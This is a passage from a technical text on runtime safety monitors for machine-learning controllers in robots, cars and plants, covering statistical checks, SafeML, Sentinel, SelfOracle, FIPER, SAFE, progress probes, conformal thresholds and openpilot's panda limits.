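Another check predicts the next command from the last few and compares the prediction with the actual command. If the valve's last three settings were 40%, 41% and 42%, a straight line predicts 43%. If such predictions have rarely been wrong by more than 3 points, the checker accepts 40% to 46%. It rejects a jump to 50%, which the three-deviation test allowed. However, it would also reject the jump if a pump had just failed and the plant needed more water. Airliners use related filters on sensor readings, and one of them let false data through on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008.

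A physical model can give a better prediction than a straight line. Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, used one to monitor a simulated car whose neural network controlled its speed as it followed another car. Every 0.1 seconds, the monitor uses the latest measurements and the largest possible measurement error to calculate the lowest and highest possible values of each car's position, speed and acceleration. It then calculates the lowest and highest commands the network could produce from inputs within those bounds. If the command that reaches the car is outside this range, something has failed.

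The range has to be narrow to be useful. The researchers added a false signal, which swung up and down by 0.3 m/s², to the network's command. An older method, from *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021), missed this fault. It treats each neuron separately, which makes the range too wide, and Xiang's monitor also made no allowance for measurement noise. The new method detected the fault by solving an optimisation problem to find the exact limits of the range, which took 6 milliseconds per step on average.

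Checking the command was not enough when the input data were wrong. In two further tests, the lead car transmitted either a position that was wrong by up to 5 metres or a speed that was wrong by up to 1 m/s. The network's command changed so little that it stayed within even the narrow range. The monitor found both faults only by also predicting a range for the distance between the cars and checking the reported distance against that range.

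This monitor can detect a faulty actuator, sensor or radio link, but not a bad decision by the network, because it calculates the range from the network's own weights. If the network has learned to accelerate when it should brake, the range will include that acceleration. The simulation was also unusually favourable, because it assumed that the distance measurement was never wrong by more than a millimetre. Larger errors would widen the range and hide more faults.

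### Shifts that last

Suppose a dirty temperature sensor makes the controller open the valve 4 percentage points too far from now on. The settings would then average 44%, and only 2.3% of them would exceed the 52% limit, so the three-deviation test would take about 44 settings on average to raise an alarm.

A cumulative-sum test adds up small deviations until they become significant. After each setting, the checker adds the amount by which it exceeds the mean, less an allowance for ordinary variation, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. With an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations (2 points) and a threshold of 5 (20 points), the rule is

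new sum = max(0, old sum + setting − 42), with an alarm above 20.

The table shows ten settings after the shift.

| Setting (%) | 45 | 42 | 47 | 41 | 46 | 44 | 43 | 47 | 42 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 19 | 19 | 22 |

None of these settings would fail the three-deviation test, but the sum passes 20 at the tenth setting. This is typical, since the settings exceed 42 by an average of 2 points and the sum therefore takes about 10 settings to reach the threshold. A second sum catches downward shifts in the same way. When nothing is wrong, the two sums together raise a false alarm about once in 465 settings, less often than the three-deviation test. The cumulative sum is worse at catching a single extreme setting. A setting of 60% adds only 18 to a sum of zero, which is too little to raise an alarm, but the three-deviation test rejects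 it immediately.

These figures assume that each setting is independent of the last. A real valve setting is usually close to the previous one, so chance deviations last longer and cause more false alarms.

Some faults leave the average unchanged. A valve that swings between 30% and 50% every minute still averages 40%. It passes the three-deviation test, and its cumulative sum returns to zero after every low setting. A distribution-distance test can detect this fault by comparing all the recent settings with the recorded ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, for example, is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that lie at or below any given value. Half the swinging valve's settings are at or below 30%, compared with fewer than 1% of the recorded settings, so the distance is 0.49. For the steady shift of 4 points, the distance is 0.38, because 69% of the recorded settings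 are below 42%, compared with 31% of the new ones. With 20 recent settings, chance produces a distance above 0.29 only about 5% of the time, so 20 would usually be enough to detect either fault.

### SafeML and its successors

In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) proposed using distances between distributions to monitor classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. During training, engineers store the distribution of each input for each category. In use, the monitor collects a batch of new inputs, groups them by the category the classifier assigned and measures how far each group lies from the stored distribution. If the distance is small, the system accepts the classifier's output. If it is borderline, the monitor collects more data. If it is large, a person or another program takes over.

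The researchers tried to estimate accuracy from the distance, using artificial patterns of points and records of simulated attacks on a computer network. On one pattern, the estimates for four good classifiers were mostly within a few percentage points of their lowest accuracy in repeated tests. A fifth classifier, which could only separate categories with a straight line, had a lowest accuracy of 51%, little better than guessing, but the estimates for it ranged from 76% to 99% across five distance measures. A straight line cannot separate that pattern, so the classifier does poorly even when new data resemble the training data.

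*Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) calculated how much data a monitor needs, which the first paper did not do. In a driving simulator where models classified driving as safe, moderate or dangerous, the monitor needed 120 samples, which took 4 seconds to collect. A car at 20 metres per second travels 80 metres in that time, so this kind of check can warn that a controller is getting worse but cannot stop a single bad steering command.

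They then tested whether the monitor could tell good batches from bad ones. With the moderate driver, they found thresholds that separated the two reasonably well for most distance measures. With the dangerous driver, the ratio of true to false alarms was much worse. This was still an easy test, because they counted a batch as bad only if the classifier got all 120 samples wrong. A classifier that was wrong half the time would also be dangerous, but the results do not show how often the monitor would detect it.

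Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, connected a SafeML monitor to a fallback. In their simulation, vehicles followed one another closely and a neural network read the speed-limit signs. The monitor compared the colours in each image with those in training images of the sign the network had identified. If the colours differed too much, the vehicle switched to a simpler form of cruise control. Without the monitor, the system could misread a sign and still classify its state as safe.

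In a table of ten cases, the monitor flagged eight images, including two that the network read correctly. The researchers also report occasional misses, but they tested mainly on misread signs and give no overall rates. The misread image they show was dark and partly hidden, which changes its colours. The same test would probably reject a correctly read sign at dusk, and could accept a clear image that the network misread for another reason.

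All three SafeML studies measured the data going into a model. Engineers could apply the same calculation to commands, but these experiments do not show how well that would work.

### Robots that keep changing their plans

Agia and colleagues developed a check that compares a controller's latest plan with its previous one, so it needs no record of similar situations. The check is part of Sentinel, a monitor for robots that learn from human demonstrations. Such a robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. If the controller is working well, the overlapping parts should roughly match.

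Sentinel generates many possible plans at each step and measures the distance between their distribution and the previous one. Comparing just two plans can mislead, because there may be several good ways to do a task. For example, a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, and a controller that chooses at random might pick left in one plan and right in the next. The distance between the distributions is close to zero if half the plans went left before and half go left now, but large if nearly all went left before and nearly all go right now. Sentinel adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that 95% of earlier successful runs stayed below.

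In the box-closing task, the check caught 99% of failures and passed 94% of successes. With the unfamiliar boxes, it passed 93% of successes, while the tests based on familiarity had passed none. In another set of simulated tests, most failures came from robots that steadily followed a wrong plan, for example by drifting away from the object. The check caught only 44% of those failures, because successive plans agreed. To catch such failures, Sentinel pairs the check with a vision-language model that analyzes video of the robot.

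On a real robot that pushed a chair, the consistency check caught 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The alarms came nearly 10 seconds into a run on average, and the researchers say the method detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them.

Later work has found the method less reliable. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that it performed poorly when the range of good actions changed with what the robot saw, as it did in most of that study's tasks. A small change in the scene can give the controller a good reason to switch plans, but the check flags the switch as a sign of failure.

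Generating many plans at every step also takes a lot of computing. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a check that takes less computing because it uses only one plan per step. The check divides the disagreement by the robot's speed, since a one-centimetre mismatch matters more when the robot is placing a cup than when it is swinging its arm across a table. It needed strong smoothing over time to detect failures well, and smoothing delays an alarm.

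Huang and colleagues tested a single-plan version of Sentinel's check against detectors trained on examples of failure. In simulation, it scored about as well on new tasks as on familiar ones (65.2% and 65.3% for one controller), whereas the nearest-neighbour test usually did worse on new tasks. On a real robot, it was right in only 1 of 24 trials. The best of the trained detectors was right in 11, so no detector did better than chance. The real robot also differed from the simulated one, and a threshold that suited one may not have suited the other.

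### Comparing a monitor with a clock

Even Sentinel's good results may depend heavily on how long the runs lasted. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) re-examined Sentinel's published data and compared its monitors with a clock that used no information about the robot. Successful runs usually ended when the robot finished the task, while failed runs lasted much longer, often until time ran out. A clock that raises an alarm whenever a run lasts longer than most successful ones can therefore appear to detect failures well. In one example, with the clock's threshold at 22.2 steps, a successful run ended at step 16 without an alarm, while a failed run triggered an alarm at step 24 and ended at step 48.

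Li and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | Clock | Sentinel's consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot pushing a chair | 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Ten simulated block-pushing settings | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| The same simulations, runs still going after a quarter of the time limit | 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.63 |

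The last row compares runs that have all lasted equally long, which removes the clock's advantage. The consistency check then does little better than guessing in most settings, and an early warning would be most useful at that point.

The way Sentinel adds up its distances makes the problem worse. The valve's cumulative sum subtracts an allowance at each step, so it stays near zero when nothing is wrong. Sentinel subtracts nothing, and a distance is never negative, so its total grows throughout every run, including successful ones. Subtracting the usual distance at each step would remove much of that growth, though the check might then detect fewer failures.

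A further experiment confirmed that run length can produce such scores. The researchers ran one robot controller through 816 new simulated attempts. The clock scored 0.500 when every run lasted the same time, and 0.965 when successful runs stopped as soon as the robot succeeded, with nothing else changed. The researchers do not conclude that Sentinel is useless, and a robot that takes far too long probably is failing. But a timer is very simple, so a history check is worth its extra complexity only if it detects failures that a timer would miss or detects them sooner.

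### What the record contains

A history check also depends on which period the record covers. If a cooling plant starts up in spring and its record is fixed then, the checker may raise alarms all summer. Engineers can avoid this by updating the record continuously, but then a slow fault becomes part of what the checker treats as normal.

Suppose the valve drifts open by 0.002 points a minute and the checker compares each setting with the average of the last 100. The average lags behind the drift by only 0.1 points, a fortieth of a standard deviation, so alarms are hardly more frequent than before. After a week, the valve is 20 points too far open. If the checker used the fixed mean of 40% instead, the settings would average 2 points above it within 17 hours, and the cumulative-sum test would then take only about 40 settings to raise an alarm. A plant could use both kinds of record and have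 an engineer investigate if the updated one moves too far from the fixed one.

The record may also contain the controller's own past errors. Suppose one in ten of the recorded valve settings was a fault that opened the valve to 60%, and the rest were normal. The mean rises to 42% and the standard deviation to 7.1 points, so the three-deviation test now accepts settings up to 63%, including the 60% fault it should catch. The nearest-pair test is even more vulnerable, because a single bad pair in the record lets the same mistake pass with a distance of zero.

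Agia and colleagues reduce this risk by setting thresholds from successful runs only, and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a trained detector that also needs no examples of failure. But a run can succeed despite a bad command. For example, a car may drift over the lane line, return before meeting oncoming traffic, and complete its journey. Unless somebody noticed the drift, the steering commands that caused it will be recorded as good.

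## Experiments with a second model that watches the first

Engineers can train a second model on the stored examples instead of comparing each command with them. This monitor model can assess situations that match no single example, but its value depends on how often it is right when the primary controller is wrong.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues warn in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025), that a neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Using the primary controller's own confidence would be simpler than running a second model, but it could miss such errors.

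### Five designs

| Design | Input | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure classifier | Sensor data, commands or both | Runs labelled as successes or failures | Likelihood of failure |
| Model of normal operation | Usually the controller's own camera images | Normal operation only | How unfamiliar the input is |
| Second model for the same task | Ideally a different sensor | The same task, ideally with different examples | Its own answer, which a program compares with the controller's |
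| Activation reader | Numbers that the controller computes between its input and its output | Successful runs, sometimes failed ones too | Likelihood of failure, or progress through the task |
| Vision-language model | Video and a written description of the task | Images and text, sometimes robot videos | Whether the task is progressing |

In the car example, the controller outputs 10 degrees of steering instead of 1 when low sun strikes the lens. A failure classifier would probably detect this if its training data included failures caused by glare. A model of normal operation would flag the glare as unfamiliar even if the controller steered correctly. A second steering model might output 1 degree, and the difference would raise an alarm, but glare could also mislead both models in the same way. An activation reader could detect the error only if the glare left a recognisable pattern in the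 controller's activations. A vision-language model could recognise that the car was leaving its lane, though probably too late.

The designs overlap, since a failure classifier can take the controller's activations as its input. The input can also be very small. Huang and colleagues built a detector whose only inputs are how much a robot's successive movement plans disagree and how large the planned movements are.

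### SelfOracle

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early model of normal operation for self-driving cars. It works in four steps.

1. Engineers train an autoencoder on images from normal driving. This is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code.
2. For each new camera image, the monitor calculates the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the rebuilt image.
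3. It averages the last few errors, so that one odd image doesn't raise an alarm.
4. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The autoencoder reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors on images from normal driving. In one case the fitted curve had a mean of 0.038 and 1% of its area above 0.065, so a threshold of 0.065 should give false alarms on about 1% of normal images.

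The experiments with SelfOracle, a monitor model, used three published steering networks in a driving simulator. The networks had learned to drive in sunshine, and the tests added darkness, rain, snow and fog. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to 6 seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. It did much better than DeepRoad, an older method that measures the distance from each new image to stored training images.

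The 1% figure applies only to sunny conditions. The table shows results for one steering network and one type of autoencoder, counted over windows of about three seconds.

| Target false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in added conditions | Share of alarms that were real in added conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 4.2% | 13.4% | 33% |
| 1% | 55% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 37% |

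In the conditions where the car needed a monitor, about two-thirds of the alarms were false. The warning time was also partly a result of the test, in which rain, snow and fog grew and faded over a 60-second cycle, so the images became unfamiliar gradually. Low sun that appears as a car rounds a bend would give much less warning. The researchers ran the monitor on recorded images, so no alarm slowed a car down.

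*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) identifies a more basic weakness in SelfOracle, whose only connection with the steering network is that both learned from the same images. SelfOracle would give two steering networks the same score for the same image, even if one was driving well and the other was about to crash. The study compares SelfOracle with ThirdEye, which uses information from inside the steering network, and with methods that estimate how uncertain the network is.

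### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A model of normal operation detects unfamiliar inputs, but a safety engineer needs to detect wrong outputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured the difference between these two tasks using image classifiers.

One of their classifiers was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and on 80.4% of the same images after moderate brightening. Suppose this classifier processes 1,000 images of each kind, and a perfect novelty detector rejects every brightened image and accepts every ordinary one. The classifier makes 63 errors on the ordinary images and 196 on the brightened ones. The detector catches the 196 but misses the 63, which are about a quarter of all the errors. It also rejects 804 correct answers, so about four out of five of its alarms are false.

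The researchers simulated such a perfect detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, with two networks for each set. The easiest sets for the detector showed objects from categories that the classifier did not know, so all its answers on them were wrong. Even on these sets, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, because the classifier also made errors on familiar images. The detector did worse on images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated. Better novelty detection cannot catch these missed errors, since the simulated detector already detected novelty perfectly.

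Engineers can also choose the wrong monitor if they test only how well it detects novel inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six existing monitors and found that ranking them by novelty detection gave a different order than ranking them by errors caught. They recommend testing a monitor on the errors of the particular network it will watch.

They also found that a monitor works slightly better when its training data excludes images the classifier got wrong. One of their classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and a monitor trained on all 50,000 would learn to treat those images as normal. Leaving such images out raised the share of errors that one monitor detected from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were real. This precaution is easy to take, and it also suits a history check whose record contains old faults.

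### Robot monitors trained only on successes

More recent monitors for robots try to separate unfamiliar situations from real failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* presents FAIL-Detect, which trains only on successful runs, and compares nine ways to score a run. The most consistent method uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise of a known size. The network's output tends to be larger for an unfamiliar observation, and the size of that output is the failure score.

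The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as placing a square on a peg, and two real ones, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use whichever score did best in each test, which an engineer could not know in advance. The better scores usually raised the alarm before a successful run would have ended. Sentinel's consistency check, which compares successive plans, usually raised it later. It also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for FAIL-Detect.

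FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only when the situation is unfamiliar and the controller is uncertain what to do. To detect unfamiliar situations, a small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on data from successful runs, and the copy becomes inaccurate on unfamiliar data. To measure uncertainty, the controller generates many plans for the same moment, and the monitor measures how widely they scatter. Plans that split neatly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right count as fairly certain, unlike plans spread over everything in between. An unfamiliar box should therefore raise no alarm if the robot's plans for closing it show little uncertainty.

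The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The table gives averages over all five.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Average time of alarm, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 78% | 30% |
| FIPER's uncertainty signal alone | 74% | 25% |
| FAIL-Detect's best score | 69% | 35% |
| Sentinel's consistency check | 68% | 42% |
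| FIPER's novelty signal alone | 67% | 18% |

The combination was more accurate than either signal alone, which supports Guérin and colleagues' argument. The 78% figure is the average of the share of failures FIPER caught (91%) and the share of successful runs it did not flag (65%). With a stricter kind of threshold, false alarms fell from 35% to 13% of successful runs, but FIPER caught only 59% of failures. The researchers chose each method's settings by its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat too favorable.

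FIPER adds up scores only over a recent period, since the researchers found that totals over the whole run detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer. A simple clock looked like a good failure detector for the same reason.

### SAFE and the controller's activations

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure classifier, also called SAFE, for vision-language-action models. At each step, the classifier reads the activations in the last layer of the robot's controller and produces a failure score. One version scores each step separately and adds up the results, and the other keeps a memory of earlier steps. Both are small networks that take less than a millisecond per step. They are trained on successful and failed runs, and people only have to label how each run ended, not when it began to go wrong.

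In the real-robot test, an arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The researchers trained the monitor on ten tasks and tested it on the other three, then repeated this with other random choices. All runs of a given task lasted equally long, so a monitor that only measured elapsed time would have done no better than guessing. The table gives each method's ranking score, which is the chance that a failed run receives a higher failure score than a successful one. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

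| Method | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding version | 87% | 64% |
| SAFE, memory version | 77% | 59% |
| Distance to stored activations | 80% | 60% |
| FAIL-Detect's best score, adapted to activations | 64% | 52% |
| Controller's own confidence, best of four measures | 59% | 54% |

SAFE was the best of these methods, but its advantage on new tasks was small. A score of 64% means the monitor would rank a failed run below a successful one more than a third of the time. The researchers suggest that failures on the real tasks were too varied to share a pattern in the activations. In simulation, the failures had more in common, and the adding version averaged 78% on new tasks, compared with 74% for the best alternative.

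The timing of some alarms raises doubts about what SAFE had learned. On one set of simulated tasks, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the alarms must have reflected the task or the scene rather than a mistake in progress. Such alarms could be used to keep a robot from starting a task it is likely to fail, but they would not help when a task that normally succeeds goes wrong halfway through. In the examples from the real robot, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip.

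### Monitors that judge progress

In some failures, the robot stops getting closer to its goal without producing strange images or erratic movements. Sentinel looks for these failures by asking its vision-language model questions about the video. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that setting up the whole monitor requires only a description of the task and some successful runs. Robometer, a newer model with 4 billion parameters, was trained on videos of successful and failed robot runs. It estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that the robot has succeeded.

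Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate progress from the controller's activations instead, using about 2,000 parameters. Their probe is a weighted sum of the activations, which they fitted to successful runs so that it falls from 1 at the start of a task to 0 at the end. The failure score is

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/T)

where t is the time so far and T the average length of a successful run. Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average. After 15 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, and the monitor raises an alarm if that exceeds its threshold.

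The researchers compared monitors on six simulated tasks, with 300 successful and 300 failed test runs. The detection figures in the table use thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of successful runs.

| Monitor | Ranking score, training tasks | Ranking score, new tasks | Failures detected halfway through | Failures detected by the end | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 91% | 90% | 19% | 64% | 0.03 ms |
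| SAFE, adding version | 93% | 90% | 8% | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE, memory version | 92% | 86% | 37% | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| FAIL-Detect's score on activations | 90% | 63% | – | – | 0.17 ms |
| Robometer | 78% | – | 8% | 33% | 550 ms |
| Robometer, after extra training on these tasks | 92% | – | 34% | 72% | 550 ms |

The detection rates are less impressive than the ranking scores but more useful to an engineer. With false alarms held to 5%, the best monitor detected 77% of failures by the end of a run, and no monitor detected more than 37% by the halfway point. Robometer matched far smaller monitors only after extra training on the tasks.

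On a real arm with new tasks, the progress probe had a ranking score of 81% for telling moments after a failure from normal ones, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's score and 60% for SAFE. This is the strongest of these results for new tasks. For tasks used in training, the probe also had the highest published average, 78%, but its six task scores average only 72%, below FAIL-Detect's 76%.

Each task had only 20 runs, so chance has a large effect on the scores. The probe scored 26% on pouring coffee beans when its training data included that task and 84% when it didn't. More training data would not normally make a monitor so much worse, so neither figure is very reliable.

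The formula also depends on elapsed time. A useless probe that always estimated that half the task remained would still produce a score that rose steadily and eventually passed the threshold in any long run. Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so such a probe might appear to work. The comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues does not include a baseline that uses only elapsed time, so it is unclear how much of the probe's success comes from the activations.

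### Two models for the same task

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check a car's perception by running two models, one that finds objects in camera images and one that finds them in lidar scans. Each model lists the type, size and distance of every object it finds. A separate program uses the car's speed and steering to work out the area that matters for safety, then checks whether the lists agree within that area. If they differ by more than a set amount, the car switches to a safe response. The researchers tried this on a model car in a laboratory and did not measure detection or false-alarm rates.

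Comparing the two models' outputs cannot show which model is wrong. If only the camera model detects a pedestrian, the car has to brake in case the pedestrian is real, so any nonexistent object that either model detects can cause a false alarm.

If both models miss the pedestrian, the lists agree and there is no alarm. Suppose a car passes 100,000 pedestrians and each model misses 1% of them. If the misses were independent, both models would miss the same 10 people. But a person half hidden behind a parked van is hard to detect with either sensor. If the lidar model misses 20% of the people whom the camera model misses, both miss 200. An engineer who multiplied the two error rates would underestimate the number of shared misses by a factor of 20.

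Such shared blind spots affect every kind of monitor model to some degree. SelfOracle and its steering network learned from the same images, so both may treat a misleading scene as ordinary. An activation reader relies entirely on what the controller has detected. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the poor result with coffee beans. A few spilled beans fill so little of the image that the controller's activations may hardly change.

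The usual reply is to make the monitor more independent by giving it another sensor, other training data or another task, but it then loses information about the controller. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured part of this loss by attaching the same kind of probe to PaliGemma, a general vision-language model that had never learned to control a robot. Its ranking score was 88%, compared with 93% for the probe on the robot's own controller. This small drop may understate the loss for a more independent monitor, because the controller was built on PaliGemma. A team could find out whether a more independent monitor works better for its own system by counting how often each monitor misses the controller's actual failures, instead of measuring each model's errors separately.

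### Setting the threshold with successful runs

Most of these monitors need a threshold for their score. Conformal prediction can set one using only successful runs, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

1. Run the robot until it has succeeded 99 times, and note the highest score that the monitor gave in each run.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

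Suppose the 95th smallest score is 12, and the robot makes another successful run under the same conditions. Nothing distinguishes this run from the other 99, so its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the order of all 100. It exceeds the threshold of 12 only if it ranks 96th to 100th, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 100, or 5%. Ties can only lower this chance. This holds however the scores are distributed and however good the monitor is.

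The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs an engineer might have collected. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between 2% and 9%. Smaller sets give weaker guarantees. FIPER had only 10 successful runs for each of its real tasks. With 10 runs, even setting the threshold at the highest score only guarantees a rate of at most 1 in 11, or 9%.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures, because the calculation used no failed runs. A monitor that produced random scores would meet the 5% limit exactly but detect only 5% of failures, since its scores would have the same distribution for failed and successful runs. The FIPER paper acknowledges that its guarantee covers only successful runs and that a guarantee about failures would need examples of failure.

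The guarantee also may not hold if conditions change. Suppose the 60th smallest of the 99 scores is 9, and dimmer lighting adds 3 points to every score. Any successful run that would have scored above 9 now scores above the alarm threshold of 12, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 40%. A change that lowered the scores would cause fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

Experiments have found that false alarms can jump when the task or conditions change. SAFE set thresholds on some tasks and tested them on others, and false alarms exceeded the limit in three of five sets of tests. FAIL-Detect's thresholds still worked in simulation when the camera moved by 10 centimetres. But when the real robot had to fold a crumpled towel or use one of a new colour, some methods flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds based on successes in the new conditions worked better. To set them,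 a team must notice the change and then collect successful runs while it has no reliable monitor.

Engineers sometimes give up the guarantee in order to catch more failures. FIPER's best results came from a threshold that changes from moment to moment, but the paper's proof does not cover such a threshold. This version raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs.

### Alarms that come too late

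A correct alarm prevents harm only if there is still time to act. Monitors that read activations need only a fraction of a millisecond to compute a score, but a failure takes time to show in that score. In the simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the memory version of SAFE raised its alarm 53% of the way through a failed run on average, and the progress probe 60%. Vision-language models also add a computing delay. Robometer takes 0.55 seconds for one judgement, during which a car at 20 metres per second would travel 11 metres.

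A late alarm can still help a robot arm recover from some failures. If the gripper has missed a cup, the arm can stop and try again after a delay of a few seconds. If the cup is already falling, the alarm can alert an operator but can't prevent the fall. FIPER argues that early warning may be worth more false alarms where people could get hurt, and suggests raising an alarm when either of its two signals is high. In its tests with the most sensitive thresholds, this caught every failure, after 2% of the time limit on average, but also stopped 95% of successful runs.

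A better solution for fast machines is to use both a hard limit and a monitor model. The hard limit can block a sudden 10-degree steering command within milliseconds, while the monitor checks for trouble that builds up over seconds, such as thickening fog. The monitor can then trigger a slowdown instead of an emergency stop, which makes its false alarms less harmful.

### Too few failures to learn from

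A failure classifier needs examples of failure, and a good controller provides few. SAFE's real-robot data included 390 failures. A car that failed dangerously once every 1,000 hours would have to drive for 390,000 hours to produce as many. Failures are currently much easier to collect from robots that run vision-language-action models. SAFE reports that these robots have a success rate of 30% to 60% on unfamiliar tasks.

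Monitors that learn only from successes answer this objection well, at least for training. In simulation, the progress probe came within two percentage points of SAFE's ranking score without using any failures, and it did just as well on new tasks. But FAIL-Detect's score fell from 90% to 63% on new tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that a new task looks unfamiliar from the start, while progress may look similar across tasks.

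But engineers still need failures to test the monitor. If a monitor catches all 10 failures in a test, its true detection rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. To show that it catches at least 99%, it would have to catch about 300 failures without a miss. Simulators can supply that many, but failures that engineers provoke may differ from those that occur in use, as Popov and Strigini warned about fault injection.

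The need for such tests is an objection to monitor models. Ferreira and colleagues note that safety monitors are traditionally simple so that engineers can rely on them, and a trained network is not simple in that sense. The progress probe comes closest, because its formula fits on one line, but nobody can tell from its 2,000 weights which failures it will miss. A proof like the one for the braking limit would need an exact description of failure, and if engineers had one, they could write it as a rule instead.

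Designers can restrict the monitor so that it can only make the machine more cautious, and have a proven limit check every command regardless of the monitor's output. A faulty monitor then cannot let through a command that the limit would have blocked. It can still cause needless stops, so it needs to be tested for false alarms.

The monitor also has to be tested again whenever the controller is retrained, because retraining changes the controller's activations and a monitor that reads them may no longer work. Retraining the monitor is quick, typically taking less than a minute for SAFE. Collecting enough failures of the new controller to test the monitor takes far longer, especially if the new controller rarely fails.

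## Checkers in use: driver assistance, robotaxis, data centres and aircraft

The right design for a checker depends largely on what the machine can do after the checker rejects an output. A car with an attentive driver can hand the steering back to the driver, and a cooling plant can return to the fixed rules that controlled it before. A driverless car has neither option, so it needs another safe plan within a fraction of a second.

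### openpilot's microcontroller

openpilot, whose lane detections Jackson and colleagues checked, comes from the company comma.ai. It steers ordinary cars and controls their speed, but it is a Level 2 system, which means that the driver must watch the road at all times. A neural network decides where the car should go. The resulting commands pass through the panda, a separate microcontroller between openpilot's main computer and the car's internal network, which lets each message through or blocks it.

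*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma's blog, describes a variable in the panda called "controls_allowed", which becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. The panda blocks control commands while the variable is false. According to the documentation of *opendbc*, the code library that contains these checks, the panda starts in a silent mode and can't send anything until someone selects a safety mode.

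While control is allowed, the panda enforces hard limits. The table shows the main limits for Ford cars, as they stood before a redesign that comma announced in 2025. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of a turn, so a larger curvature means a tighter turn.

| Quantity | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 2 m/s² | One second of wrong acceleration adds 2 m/s |
| Braking | 3.5 m/s² | One second of wrong braking removes 3.5 m/s |
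| Curvature | 0.02 per metre | No turn has a radius below 50 metres |
| Gap between commanded and actual curvature, above 10 m/s | 0.002 per metre | At 20 m/s, a command can add about 0.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration |
| Increase in curvature from one message to the next | 0.0002 per metre at 5 m/s, falling to 0.0001 at 25 m/s and above | The car tightens a turn gradually |
| Difference between two readings of the car's speed | 2 m/s | A larger difference ends automatic control |

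The panda blocks a command that breaks a limit rather than trimming it, and the car receives no new command until an acceptable one arrives. openpilot's software normally stays inside the limits, which keeps needless rejections rare. On some Toyotas, for example, it has requested at most 1.5 m/s² of acceleration, although the panda would have allowed 2 m/s².

The braking limit protects the car from a false alarm in the neural network, but it also rules out an emergency stop. From 30 m/s, a car braking at 3.5 m/s² needs 129 metres to stop, compared with 56 metres at 8 m/s². The panda therefore blocks any message that would disable a Ford's own automatic emergency braking, which can brake harder.

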